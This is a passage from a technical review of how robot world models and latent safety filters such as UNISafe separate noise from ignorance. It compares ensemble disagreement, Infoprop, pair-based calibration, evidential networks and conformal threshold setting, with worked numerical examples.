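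In this example, both members may have learned the noise correctly. A wide prediction outside the training data can hide ignorance even where there is no noise. Some networks predict larger variances for unfamiliar inputs, and researchers disagree about what to call these variances. Seo and colleagues treat the largest variance predicted by any member as a measure of noise. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), which is about training controllers from fixed recordings, says the same quantity captures both noise and ignorance.

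UNISafe's car test supports the second description. Although the recordings never entered the forbidden region, a filter that used only the largest predicted variance classified safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5, so the predicted variance must have carried some information about missing data. The JRD did better, at 0.94, so the larger variance did not hide the disagreement in this test. But the car's world contained little noise, so the test does not show what happens when a filter must also let the car through a very noisy place.

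### When members predict different variances

Disagreement about the variance can make the JRD negative, which is impossible for mutual information. If two members predict the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 100, the JRD in one dimension is −0.95. Two identical predictions would give 0, so the filter would rate this disagreement as more familiar than perfect agreement.

Much smaller differences have the same effect in many dimensions. Suppose one member's standard deviation is 10% larger than the other's in each of 30 dimensions. With equal means, the JRD is −0.45, and moving the means apart raises it to at most −0.10. This happens because the order-2 entropy of the averaged distribution depends mainly on the narrowest member, while the average of the members' entropies gives the wide ones full weight. A member that responds to an unfamiliar input with a wide prediction can therefore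 lower the score. The effect is weaker if each member is wider in some dimensions and narrower in others, because the differences partly cancel.

Berger and colleagues used a different score for their ensemble, the geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average KL divergence from the members' predictions to their average. The geometric version replaces that average prediction with the geometric mean of the predictions, rescaled so that its total probability is 1. The geometric mean of Gaussians is also a Gaussian, so the score has an exact formula. The score is never negative. In the example with 30 dimensions and a 10% difference in width, it is 0.07 when the means are equal.

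For two members with equal variances, the geometric divergence is Δ²/8σ². It almost equals the JRD when the predictions overlap heavily, but it has no upper limit. At Δ = 1 and σ = 0.1, it is 12.5, while the JRD is 0.693. This means it can rank very unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't measure expected information gain. It doesn't solve the problem of hidden ignorance, because it also divides by the predicted variance.

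### Latents with several peaks

All these formulas assume Gaussian predictions, which Seo and colleagues list as a limitation. In the flip zone, the true distribution has two peaks. Suppose one member has learned that a step turns the car 3.6 degrees left or right, and another has learned that the turn is 4.0 degrees, each give or take 0.1 degrees. If the members could represent both peaks, their predictions would hardly overlap, and the JRD would be 0.675. A single Gaussian has to cover both peaks, so each member's prediction has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 4 degrees. The JRD is then 0.0007, which barely reflects the members' disagreement about the size of the turn.

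Categorical latents can cause the opposite error. The RSSMs for the robot-arm tasks use categorical latents of the same size as DreamerV2's, stored as 1,024 numbers. In each group of 32, one number is 1 and the rest are 0. A Gaussian with a separate variance for each number treats the numbers as independent. If one class represents a left turn and another a right turn, and the two members again give a left turn probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the mutual information is 0.082 nats. Gaussians with the correct means and variances give a JRD of 0.17, because they count the disagreement twice, once for each class.

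### Why the ensemble is separate from the RSSM

An ensemble of complete RSSMs would be a poor way to measure ignorance, because separately trained RSSMs would represent the same scene by different latent states and their predictions could not be compared directly. Training several transition networks around one shared encoder avoids this but brings back the moving target. Seo and colleagues also point out that an RSSM learns by matching two distributions, so the usual methods for training ensembles of regression networks do not carry over. World models are also growing, and several copies of a large one may not fit on a robot. UNISafe computes the latent state and its uncertainty in less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, and its ensemble needs 2 to 4 gigabytes of graphics memory.

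The disadvantage is that the small networks and the RSSM can make different mistakes. The filter predicts future states with the RSSM's transition network, but the score measures disagreement among the small networks. If the small networks all learn a transition correctly and the RSSM does not, the score will be low even though the imagined future is wrong. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty.

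The meaning of the score also depends on which part of the latent state the ensemble predicts. Seo and colleagues describe the target as the next latent state. Berger and colleagues predict only the next deterministic memory h, and cite UNISafe as a precedent. The RSSM computes the next h exactly from the current state and action, so this target contains no noise, and a steering flip affects it only one step later. An ensemble that predicts h can still detect unfamiliar inputs, because its members have had less training in reproducing the RSSM's output there. But its predicted variance would reflect only the members' own errors, so dividing by it would not correct for noise in the world.

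Berger and colleagues tested whether such an ensemble detects the errors that build up in imagination. They trained five RSSMs on each of four simulated control tasks. For each model, they chose ten starting states with low disagreement and ten with high disagreement, and imagined 50 steps ahead. A decoder converted the latent states into body positions, which they compared with the positions from a simulator running the same actions. The position errors grew in both groups, but disagreement stayed low in the low-disagreement group and quickly fell to the same level in the other.

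Part of that fall may come from how the states were selected, because states chosen for extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. This selection effect cannot explain the results from familiar starts, where the error grew while the disagreement stayed low. One-step disagreement alone therefore cannot show whether a long imagined sequence is still accurate.

### Infoprop

*On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infoprop, a method that keeps noise in imagined sequences while tracking ignorance separately. It was developed for models of directly observed quantities, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. These models are usually ensembles of Gaussian predictors. The standard way to imagine a sequence is to pick a random member at each step and draw the next state from its prediction. The spread of the sequences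 then becomes too wide, because it includes the disagreement between members as well as the noise.

In one dimension, Infoprop replaces each such step with the following procedure.

1. It estimates the noise variance σ² as the harmonic mean of the members' variances, and computes a combined mean μ that gives narrow predictions more weight.
2. It estimates the ignorance v as the average squared distance of the members' means from μ.
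3. It draws a state x from a random member, as the standard method does.
4. It treats x as a measurement of the true next state with error variance v. The Kalman update moves the estimate from μ to μ + σ²/(σ² + v) × (x − μ), and leaves a variance of σ²v/(σ² + v).
5. It draws the next state from a Gaussian with this mean and variance.

Over many draws, Infoprop's next states have a variance of exactly σ². With σ² = 0.04 and v = 0.01, the standard method produces a variance of 0.05 and Infoprop 0.04. The difference accumulates over long sequences. On a simulated random walk of 100 steps, Infoprop's sequences followed the true distribution closely, while the standard method's spread too far. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) illustrates the same effect.

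The variance left in step 4 measures how uncertain the true next state still is after drawing x. Infoprop converts this variance into an entropy and sums it along the sequence. It stops the sequence if one step's entropy exceeds the 99th percentile found on recorded data, or if the sum becomes too large. On a simulated one-legged robot, this allowed sequences of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the recorded data. Two earlier methods stopped after 10 or 11 steps and still produced more outliers. Agents trained on Infoprop's data matched or outperformed those of the earlier methods on several tasks. On a simulated humanoid, training became unstable although the imagined data remained accurate. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that the agent overfitted.

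Infoprop's remaining variance is not a replacement for the JRD in a safety filter. The table compares the scores for two members whose means are 1 apart, so v = 0.25.

| σ | JRD | Geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence | Infoprop's remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.693 | 12.5 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.380 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.235 |

The remaining variance rises with the noise, while the two divergences fall. It can't exceed σ², so it stays small if the members make narrow predictions that contradict each other. If the members predict a noise variance of 0.0001 in the unrecorded corner and v is 0.25, the remaining variance is 0.0001. In the flip zone, with a noise variance of 1 and v = 0.01, it is 0.0099, about a hundred times as large. A filter that used the remaining variance as a hazard score would wrongly rank the flip zone as more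 hazardous than the unrecorded corner.

Frauenknecht and colleagues designed the quantity for a different purpose, to decide how long imagined data remain useful for training. Their derivation assumes that, wherever the method uses the model, its predictions are unbiased and do not underestimate the noise. Either assumption may not hold in the corner. A filter could still keep σ² and v separate, using σ² to generate realistic outcomes and v to judge whether the model has learned enough.

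### What latent models would need

A latent model would need a noise estimate that matches the real spread of the next latent state to use Infoprop's separation. An RSSM's prior does not provide this reliably. A separate ensemble could if it predicted the mean of the encoder's next distribution, which reflects the outcome of a steering flip but not the encoder's random draw. The ensemble would also have to help generate imagined transitions. In UNISafe, it only scores them, and the RSSM draws the next z from its own prior.

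A Kalman update requires Gaussian distributions, so categorical latents need a different formula. Each ensemble member could output a probability for every class, which would represent a left-or-right outcome correctly. The mutual information of a single variable then has an exact formula. Summing it over all 32 variables would count shared events more than once, as summing entropies does for the prior, so a good score for the whole latent state would have to account for dependence between the variables.

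The score would also need to accumulate over time, as it does in Infoprop. A running total would keep the warning from an unfamiliar transition even after the imagined sequence had drifted back to familiar states. It would not catch sequences that start in a familiar state and go wrong while every step looks familiar. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve this, because the problem comes from how RSSMs learn their latent dynamics. They suggest restructuring the latent space or changing how the model infers its latents, for example with the smoothed beliefs Becker and Neumann proposed.

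## Methods that do not depend on ensemble disagreement

An ensemble reveals ignorance only where its members differ, and members that share an encoder or a wrong assumption can all make the same mistake. Several methods estimate ignorance without comparing ensemble members. Some correct the model's prediction error for noise, some need two outcomes of the same situation, and evidential networks output an estimate of ignorance directly. Researchers developed most of these methods for exploration or image classification. Many are hard to use in a safety filter, which has to work from fixed recordings and judge an action before the robot takes it.

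### Subtracting the predicted noise

The squared error of a prediction consists of noise and whatever the model has not learned. If a network can predict the size of the noise, subtracting it should leave the part worth exploring. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, built an exploring agent on this idea. (The paper later appeared as *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs*.)

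The agent's network outputs a predicted next observation ŝ and a predicted variance σ̂². If s′ is the observation that actually follows, training minimises, for each dimension,

(s′ − ŝ)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) ln σ̂²

and the agent's reward is the average over dimensions of

(s′ − ŝ)² − η σ̂²

where λ and η are constants. If both are 1, the predicted variance settles at the average squared error, and the average reward falls to zero even at a noisy TV.

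Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this on Noisy MNIST, where only the 1s lead to random images. With the noise subtracted, the rewards for the two digits became equal. When Hou and colleagues repeated the test, the rewards took about 400 training steps to reach zero. Until then they differed between the digits, so an agent would have preferred the random transitions.

In a grid world with four or six rooms, one action filled about half of the next observation with random values. The agent explored almost as well with this noisy TV as without it, while an agent rewarded for the plain error visited far fewer places.

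The constants make these results weaker evidence for the noise estimate than they seem. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that σ̂² settles at the average squared error divided by λ. The grid-world agent used λ = 0.1 and η = 1, so at the TV it would eventually subtract about ten times the noise, though Mavor-Parker and colleagues set negative rewards to zero. In two video games they used λ = 1 and η = 2, which makes the average reward in a noisy place negative. Subtracting too much keeps an agent away from the TV more reliably, whether or not the noise estimate is accurate. A filter that used the same score would rate the noisiest places as the most familiar.

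Even with λ = η = 1, the method can subtract error caused by ignorance along with error caused by noise. The predicted variance, like an RSSM's prior, can grow to cover a turn that the network has not learned. The reward is then zero, although more training would remove the error.

The unrecorded corner is even harder, because σ̂² is extrapolated there. If the prediction misses by 0.5 and σ̂² is 0.01, the score is 0.24, which would raise an alarm. If σ̂² is 1, the same miss gives a score of −0.75. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that noise estimates may be unreliable where data is unfamiliar.

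The score also depends on s′, which is available only after the car has acted, so a filter could use the score only as a late alarm. The car would have moved only 5 centimetres by then, which may be acceptable, but the filter could not steer it away from the corner in advance. Another network could learn to predict the excess error from the state and action alone, an approach that Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) describe in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. But that network would also learn from the recordings, none of which comes from the corner.

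### Rewarding falling error

Another way to ignore noise is to reward the agent when its error falls, not when it is high. Hou and colleagues call their version learning progress monitoring. The agent updates its model at regular intervals, and a second network, g, learns how large the previous model's errors were. The reward is

g(o, a) − ln MSE(o′, ô′)

where o is the current observation, a the action, o′ the next observation and ô′ the current model's prediction of it. MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels or dimensions. The first term is the expected log error of the previous model, and the second is the log error of the current one.

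If an update halves the error on a learnable transition, the reward is ln 2, or 0.69. At a noisy TV, updates leave the error unchanged, so the average reward is about zero from the beginning. The agent leaves the TV sooner because it never has to estimate the noise. On Noisy MNIST, its rewards for both kinds of transition were similar throughout and reached zero after about 150 steps.

Noise can still make progress hard to detect. Suppose the learnable part of the error falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Without noise, the reward is 0.69. With a noise variance of 1, the total error falls only from 1.1 to 1.05, and the reward is 0.047.

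Hou and colleagues also tested the progress agent in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, which it saw through a camera. With a wall of random pixels in the middle room, the agent visited 1,434 places, the most of any method. It also visited the most, 1,340, when standing idle replaced the camera image with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier observations did best, with 1,276 places. In the Atari game Space Invaders, adding noise lowered the progress agent's score by 3.9%, while the method that had scored highest without noise lost its entire score.

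They also prove that, under their assumptions, the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information. They describe the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but the theorem shows only that the reward is at least a constant times the gain, so a large reward can accompany a small gain. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere, so it does not cover a world where only some places are noisy.

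The main problem for a filter is that progress can be zero for two reasons. In the flip zone, the error stops falling because only noise is left. In the unrecorded corner, the error never falls because the model gets no data from there. An exploring agent can tell the two apart by visiting the region. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the reward had faded as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when it entered an unseen region after about 20 million steps. A filter trained offline has a frozen model, so its progress is zero everywhere. One could save the progress measured during training and look it up later, but there would be no entry for the corner.

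### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) uses a bet on a die roll to separate noise from ignorance. Someone who bets on a six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can infer afterwards that the die showed another number. The loss follows from that fact and the rules of the game. Similarly, a model that has learned a transition should be able to reconstruct the outcome once it has the result of the chance event.

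They add a hindsight variable, written ξ here. One network infers ξ from the state, the action and the next state that actually followed. A second network, f, reconstructs the next state from s, a and ξ. The reward for a state and action is the average of

(1/λ) ‖s′ − f(s, a, ξ)‖² + ln[ p(ξ | s, a) / p(ξ) ]

with λ now setting the weight of the first term. That term is large when the learned dynamics cannot explain the outcome even in hindsight. Alone it would be useless, because the first network could copy s′ into ξ and make every reconstruction perfect. The second term prevents this. Its average is zero only if ξ is independent of the state and action, so ξ cannot carry anything that the model could have predicted from them.

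In the flip zone, ξ can record whether the steering command was reversed. Elsewhere, it can be an imaginary coin toss that f ignores. Once the networks have learned this, both terms are zero, whereas an RSSM's divergence from posterior to prior stays above zero in the flip zone.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward is zero at the best network weights if the networks can represent the true dynamics. The result covers only the states and actions the agent visits.

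The experiments added the hindsight variable to BYOL-Explore, an agent that seeks out situations where it mispredicts learned image features. In a maze with four moving obstacles and a marker behind each, the original agent reached all four markers when there was no noise, but barely got past the second when the obstacles moved at random. When one action filled the image with random pixels, the original agent chose that action endlessly. The version with the hindsight variable explored the whole maze in both noisy cases. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and without the game's own rewards, the original agent made almost no progress, while the new version found most of the rooms. Both experiments used three runs per method.

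The second term is hard to compute, so a third network estimates it by comparing matching and mismatched combinations of state, action and ξ. The estimate is a lower bound, so if this network is too weak, ξ can carry predictable information with little penalty, and the reward may disappear before the model has learned the transition.

A filter has a more basic problem, because before the robot acts there is no outcome from which to infer ξ. The filter could draw ξ at random and use f to generate possible next states, but their spread would represent environment noise rather than the model's ignorance. Jarrett and colleagues also warn that f may not give realistic outcomes for an arbitrary ξ.

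### Two outcomes of the same situation

The methods so far learn from one outcome per situation, which leaves an ambiguity that no network can resolve without further assumptions. For example, suppose one bag holds only fair coins, and another holds identical-looking coins, half of which always land heads and half always tails. If someone draws coins from one of the bags and tosses each once, about half the tosses come up heads whichever bag it is, and the best prediction for the next coin is a 50% chance of heads. That is the true probability for a fair coin, but for a coin from the second bag the true probability is 0 or 1, and the prediction is 50% only because the coins look the same.

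Tossing each coin twice distinguishes the two bags. In the first bag, heads–heads, heads–tails, tails–heads and tails–tails are equally common, while in the second, both tosses of a coin always match.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this into a training method. The model predicts the first outcome and then predicts the second after seeing the first. If it already has the right odds, the first outcome is no help. If the first outcome changes the prediction, something about the situation was missing. For an outcome y, they measure the ignorance as

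V(y) = p(y) × [ p(y | y) − p(y) ]

where p(y | y) is the predicted probability of y after the model has already seen y once. For the first bag, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the second, it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. In a third bag, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. One head then raises the probability of another to 0.82, and V is 0.16. The total variance of a toss is 0.25, which leaves 0.09 for noise, exactly the variance of a 90:10 coin.

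Johnson and colleagues prove that V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning that pairs occur as often as it predicts. The proof assumes nothing about the coins. For example, if the model predicts 50% for a group of coins and V = 0.001, at least 95% of them must have a true probability between 36% and 64%.

In the main test, each photograph had labels from more than 50 people, and the task was to predict how often people would choose each label. A harder version scrambled the middle of each photograph and added more classes. The table compares each method's estimate of its own squared error with the actual error.

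| Method | Estimated error, normal images | Actual | Estimated error, harder version | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble's actual error almost tripled on the harder version, while its estimate stayed at 0.014. Its members failed in similar ways, so their disagreement did not increase. The networks trained on pairs had errors similar to the ensemble's but estimated them far more accurately.

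In a test closer to robotics, a model learned from experts who crossed a frozen lake and always avoided an unsafe patch of ice. The experts could see the patch, but the model was shown it only half the time. Ordinary imitation would make the model cross at random when the patch was hidden. The two experts in each training pair faced the same patch, so if one crossed safely at some point, the other was more likely to cross there too. The model's probability for a path across the lake therefore rose when it was given that path as the first expert's answer. Johnson and colleagues rejected paths for which the ratio p(y) / p(y | y) differed from 1 by more than 0.05. With the patch hidden, only paths around the lake remained.

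In their experiment, a language model made statements about the digits of π. For a digit it had not learned, the model assigned a probability of 0.2% to the statement that the digit is spelled S-E-V-E-N. After it saw that statement once as an example, the probability rose to 2.4%. The ratio p(y) / p(y | y) was 0.094, close to the one-in-ten chance that an unknown digit is a seven. The initial probability was low partly because a true statement can be phrased in many ways, and dividing by p(y | y) corrects for that.

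*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea from pairs to sets of k outcomes. The model predicts a mixture of distributions, such as "half these coins always land heads and half always land tails". It is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same prediction, the true distributions form that mixture. The paper proves that the entropy formula's noise term then equals the true noise averaged over those inputs, and its ignorance term equals the average divergence from the true distributions to their mean. This partly answers Wimmer and colleagues' objection that the noise term depends on the model's own estimates, because repeated observed outcomes constrain those estimates.

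Two outcomes per input are enough for the variance formula. In general, part of the error bound shrinks as 1/√k, where k is the number of outcomes per input, so for a yes-or-no outcome, reducing that part to 0.1 takes k = 100. The method can also correct a trained model by grouping inputs according to the model's prediction, collecting repeated outcomes for each group, and using their observed frequencies as the new mixture. For a yes-or-no outcome, the guarantee requires about 1,000 pairs per group to match the frequencies of pairs to within 0.1 with 95% probability.

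For a continuous quantity, such as the car's turn in one step, pairs give the squared error of the predicted mean without the noise. If μ is the prediction and y₁ and y₂ are independent outcomes of the same situation, then

average of (y₁ − μ)(y₂ − μ) = (true mean − μ)²

because independent noise cancels in the product. Suppose the flips turn the car 3.6 degrees left or right with equal probability, but the model predicts an average turn of 0.5 degrees. The ordinary squared error is 13.2, nearly all of it noise. The product averages 0.25, which is the model's own error. The individual products vary widely, however, and it takes about 17,000 pairs to reduce the standard error of their average to 0.1. Pairs remove the noise from the estimate but still need more data where there is more of it.

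### Where pairs can come from

A simulator can easily produce pairs by saving its complete state, running an action, restoring the state, and running the action again with new random numbers. For an RSSM, both runs must also share a past, because the prediction depends on the memory h. In the car's world, each run would draw a new steering flip while everything else stayed the same.

Whether this method counts a source of variation as noise depends on what the simulator restores for the second run. On the road whose friction differs between drives, friction contributes a variance of 0.49 and fresh variation at each step contributes 0.25. If the second run keeps the friction of the first, the first turns of the two runs have a covariance of 0.49, and the method counts the friction as ignorance. If the simulator draws a new friction value, the covariance is zero and the method counts all 0.74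 as noise. An ensemble trained on many drives always does the same. Pairs with the same friction reveal what the robot could still learn about the road, much as the pairs on the frozen lake revealed the hidden patch.

A physical robot can return to roughly the same place and repeat an action, but it cannot restore the world exactly, and the small differences between attempts look like noise. If unrecorded errors in the starting heading add a variance of 0.25 to each turn, the estimated noise on that road rises from 0.25 to 0.50. Some events happen only once, such as a patient's health outcome (an example from Ahdritz and colleagues) or a robot spilling the contents of a bag.

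Sampling two futures from the RSSM itself would not help tell noise from ignorance, though it would take little compute. Both samples come from the RSSM's own prior, so they are independent given the state even if that prior is wrong.

Pairs also do not solve the problem of the unrecorded corner. The guarantees hold on average for inputs like those in the calibration data. Far from those data, Johnson and colleagues' ratio sometimes exceeded 10,000, although it cannot exceed 1 in a calibrated model. Engineers who can put a simulated car in the corner to collect pairs can also record ordinary drives there and remove the gap. Where recordings exist but a prediction remains wide, pairs are more useful because they show whether the cause is noise or something the model has failed to learn. They could also show whether an ensemble's score is high where the model's error is large.

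### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both noise and ignorance by outputting a distribution over possible predictions. For a coin, this distribution might be spread evenly over all probabilities of heads, or concentrated near 50%. The main attraction, according to *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the method needs only a single pass through one network, which takes less computation than an ensemble.

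For continuous quantities, the usual choice is the normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) applies to an agent's estimates of future reward. The network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β. The predicted mean is γ, and the two kinds of uncertainty are

noise = β / (α − 1)

ignorance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The ignorance is the noise divided by ν, just as the variance of an average of n observations is σ²/n. If training makes ν behave like n, one can read it as the number of observations behind the prediction.

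In 2026, *Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* applied this approach to a latent world model. Its method, MUARL, extends TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in a latent space without reconstructing images. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TD-MPC2 trains its predictions by minimising the squared distance between the predicted and actual next latent state. This loss trains the model to predict a single point, with no estimate of spread. MUARL adds estimates of noise and ignorance, and its planner penalises both predicted safety violations and model uncertainty. MUARL adjusts the two penalties automatically as it learns.

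In a navigation task with a simulated car, the evidential estimate detected out-of-distribution situations markedly better than a stochastic ensemble and a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how probable an input is. On the Safety Gymnasium navigation benchmarks, MUARL satisfied the safety limits more often and had fewer violations than other agents, both with and without a world model. Its task performance was competitive, and it added only modest computation. These results make the method attractive for a filter, but the detection result shows only that the estimate rises where data are missing. A filter also requires an estimate that stays low in familiar places that are very noisy.

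Theory gives reasons to doubt that it will. The usual training data contain one outcome per situation, and the likelihood of single outcomes does not determine ν. Consider two sets of outputs with the same γ and with α = 3:

| ν | β | Noise | Ignorance | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Both predict the same distribution for the next outcome, so no number of single outcomes can distinguish them. As in the coin problem, pairs of outcomes from the same situation could, because their covariance would be 1.0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Without pairs, the choice depends on extra terms in the loss and on how the network generalises.

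Bengs and colleagues object more broadly that ignorance is a property of the learner, not of the data, so a loss function has no true value to compare it with. They argue that most methods have parameters that directly change the amount of ignorance they output, which makes the result largely arbitrary. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) finds problems with identifiability and convergence across classification, regression and counting tasks, and concludes that evidential measures of ignorance are relative, not absolute.

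A relative measure could be enough for a filter, since a threshold needs only the right order, but the order can also be wrong. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Wornell and colleagues, 2024) shows that the ignorance estimate of many evidential methods does not vanish even with infinite data. Suppose the loss keeps ν near 10 in the flip zone, where the noise variance is 1. The estimated ignorance there stays near 0.1 after any number of visits. If the network outputs ν = 0.1 in the unrecorded corner but predicts a noise variance of only 0.001, its ignorance estimate there is 0.01, and the corner appears ten times as familiar as the flip zone. Using 1/ν as the score would remove the noise variance, as the JRD does by dividing by the predicted variance, and would rank the two places correctly. The score would still depend on ν, which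 single outcomes do not determine.

Shen and colleagues explain the good practical results by arguing that evidential networks detect out-of-distribution inputs, even though they measure uncertainty poorly. MUARL's results fit this explanation. A defender could reasonably argue that a safety filter needs exactly such a detector in the corner. However, this defence gives up the claim to separate noise from ignorance, and an engineer would have to test the detector in noisy places as well. Shen and colleagues suggest that adding uncertainty about the network's own weights can make the estimates more faithful, but this requires more computation, which reduces the main advantage over an ensemble.

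### Samples from one stochastic model

Some recent world models estimate uncertainty from the spread of a single model's samples. In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) train a network that turns random numbers into possible future latent states. For each candidate plan, they draw ten futures and compute their variance, averaged over the latent dimensions. All ten futures come from the same weights, so their variance is the full spread of one prediction, although the paper describes the samples as an ensemble and the variance as disagreement.

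Feng and colleagues' link to information gain has the same problem. They calculate how much an outcome would reveal about the random numbers that generated it. Given those numbers, the predicted future is fixed, so the gain equals the entire entropy of the prediction. Even a perfectly understood coin toss therefore yields the maximum gain for a two-way outcome. Plan2Explore instead measures how much an outcome would reveal about which model is right.

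The variance can still help a robot search. In a simulated kitchen, a robot had to find a fridge. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, adding the variance as an exploration bonus raised successes from one in six to five in six. When the fridge was almost fully visible, successes fell slightly, from 21 to 19 out of 22. The hidden fridge made the predicted futures vary, and the robot could remove that uncertainty by turning its camera. This result does not require the variance to distinguish a hidden object from a random event. A safety filter that used the variance as a hazard score would block the flip zone no matter how many recordings covered it, and it could miss the unrecorded corner if the model's ten futures there happened to agree.

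## Tests in safety filters that treat ignorance as a hazard

UNISafe, by Seo and colleagues, is the best-documented filter that treats a model's ignorance as a hazard. It prevented many accidents that a latent safety filter without an uncertainty score failed to prevent. It is less clear whether UNISafe can distinguish noisy places from places missing from its training data, because no test of it varied noise and missing data separately.

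### How a high score becomes a hazard

UNISafe uses the JRD as the score u in the combined margin, so a JRD above the threshold ε counts as a failure. It trains the value function on imagined sequences that start in recorded states and run for up to 20 steps for the simulated car and 30 for the robot arm. Even a familiar state gets a negative value if every action from it eventually leads to high scores.

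While the robot is working, the filter replaces the controller's action in either of two cases:

- The JRD of the proposed action exceeds ε.
- The safety value of the predicted next state is at or below a small threshold δ, which was 0.1 in one of the robot-arm tasks.

The value function takes only the latent state and the action as input, not the uncertainty score. The score affects the value function through the margins used in training, so an engineer who changes ε must retrain it.

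### Setting the threshold

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on whole trajectories.

1. They set aside recordings that neither the world model nor the ensemble trains on: 500 trajectories for the car, 100 for a task in which a robot arm plucks a block from a stack, and 30 for the game Jenga.
2. For each trajectory, they compute the JRD of every transition and find the value that 95% of them do not exceed (90% in Jenga). This value is the trajectory's score.
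3. They sort the trajectory scores and choose ε so that about 95% of them do not exceed it (again 90% in Jenga). For the car, ε is the 476th smallest of the 500 scores.

Seo and colleagues calibrate on trajectories because conformal calibration requires interchangeable cases, and the transitions within a trajectory depend on each other. Using each trajectory's highest JRD would give a stricter guarantee. But the estimates are noisy, and the researchers found that a few erratic values raised the threshold so much that the filter missed unfamiliar transitions.

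A new trajectory of the same kind has at least a 95% chance of keeping at least 95% of its transitions within the threshold, so on average false alarms affect at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75% of such transitions. With the Jenga settings, the limit is 19%.

These probabilities are averages over all possible calibration sets, and the result from a single small set can be worse. With 30 trajectories, there is about a one-in-ten chance that the true share of trajectories within the limit is below 83% instead of the intended 90%. With the car's 500, the share typically varies by only about one percentage point.

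### Where the false alarms fall

The guarantee limits false alarms over all the data, not in each place. Suppose every recorded drive has 100 steps, five of which are turns inside the flip zone, and those five have the highest scores. Their values then don't affect the calibration, because each drive's score is its 95th smallest step score, which comes from ordinary road. The resulting ε can be lower than every score from the flip zone, in which case the filter would reject every turn there on every drive and the guarantee would still hold.

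The same can happen if only a few drives visit the zone but stay there a long time. The exact values of the 24 highest of the 500 trajectory scores don't affect ε, as long as they remain the highest. If 20 drives spend most of their time in the flip zone, all 20 can be among those 24, and the filter may be useless for that kind of trip.

If the JRD gave noisy regions ordinary scores, false alarms would not concentrate there. If it doesn't, calibration cannot make up for it. Engineers could check for the problem by counting false alarms separately in each region. Mootz and colleagues already group similar latent states and actions into cells to find where safe and unsafe transitions are hard to tell apart. The same grouping could reveal a flip zone where the filter rejects nearly everything.

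The calibration also puts no limit on missed hazards. Seo and Bajcsy, who calibrate a different score on familiar data, state that such a detector's ability to reject unfamiliar states depends on the score it has learned. Mootz and colleagues instead set the threshold from held-out unsafe actions, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with at most a chosen probability. A 5% limit requires at least 19 recorded hazards. The limit applies only to hazards like the recorded ones, so it does not cover an accident in the unrecorded corner. It also allows any number of false alarms, and a poor classifier typically meets it by refusing more safe actions.

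### When the fallback action is unfamiliar too

Replacing an unfamiliar action does not help if the replacement is equally unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues therefore describe a halting rule in which the filter, after rejecting the controller's action, also computes the JRD of the fallback action. If that also exceeds ε, the robot stops and asks for human help.

In Jenga demonstrations of the rule, the score stayed below the threshold when the target block's colour changed, and the filter kept working. When the scene looked very different from the training images, the robot stopped. These were individual demonstrations, so they do not show how often the rule would stop a robot unnecessarily.

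Noise could cause such unnecessary stops. If it inflated the score of every action in some place, the filter would reject both the controller's action and the fallback, and the robot would halt in a place its model has learned well. In the flip zone, the car could still drive straight on, because reversing a steering command of zero changes nothing. If wheel slip made every movement uncertain, it would have no such option. Halting also has to be possible and safe, and the simulated car cannot stop because it always drives at 1 metre per second.

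### The simulated car

In one car test, the failure region was two strips along the edges of the map. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 1,000 trajectories that never entered these strips, so the filter had no examples of failure and had to rely on uncertainty alone. Because the car's equations of motion are known, they could compute which states were truly safe and check the filter's output against the result. They set the thresholds for all the uncertainty scores using the same held-out recordings.

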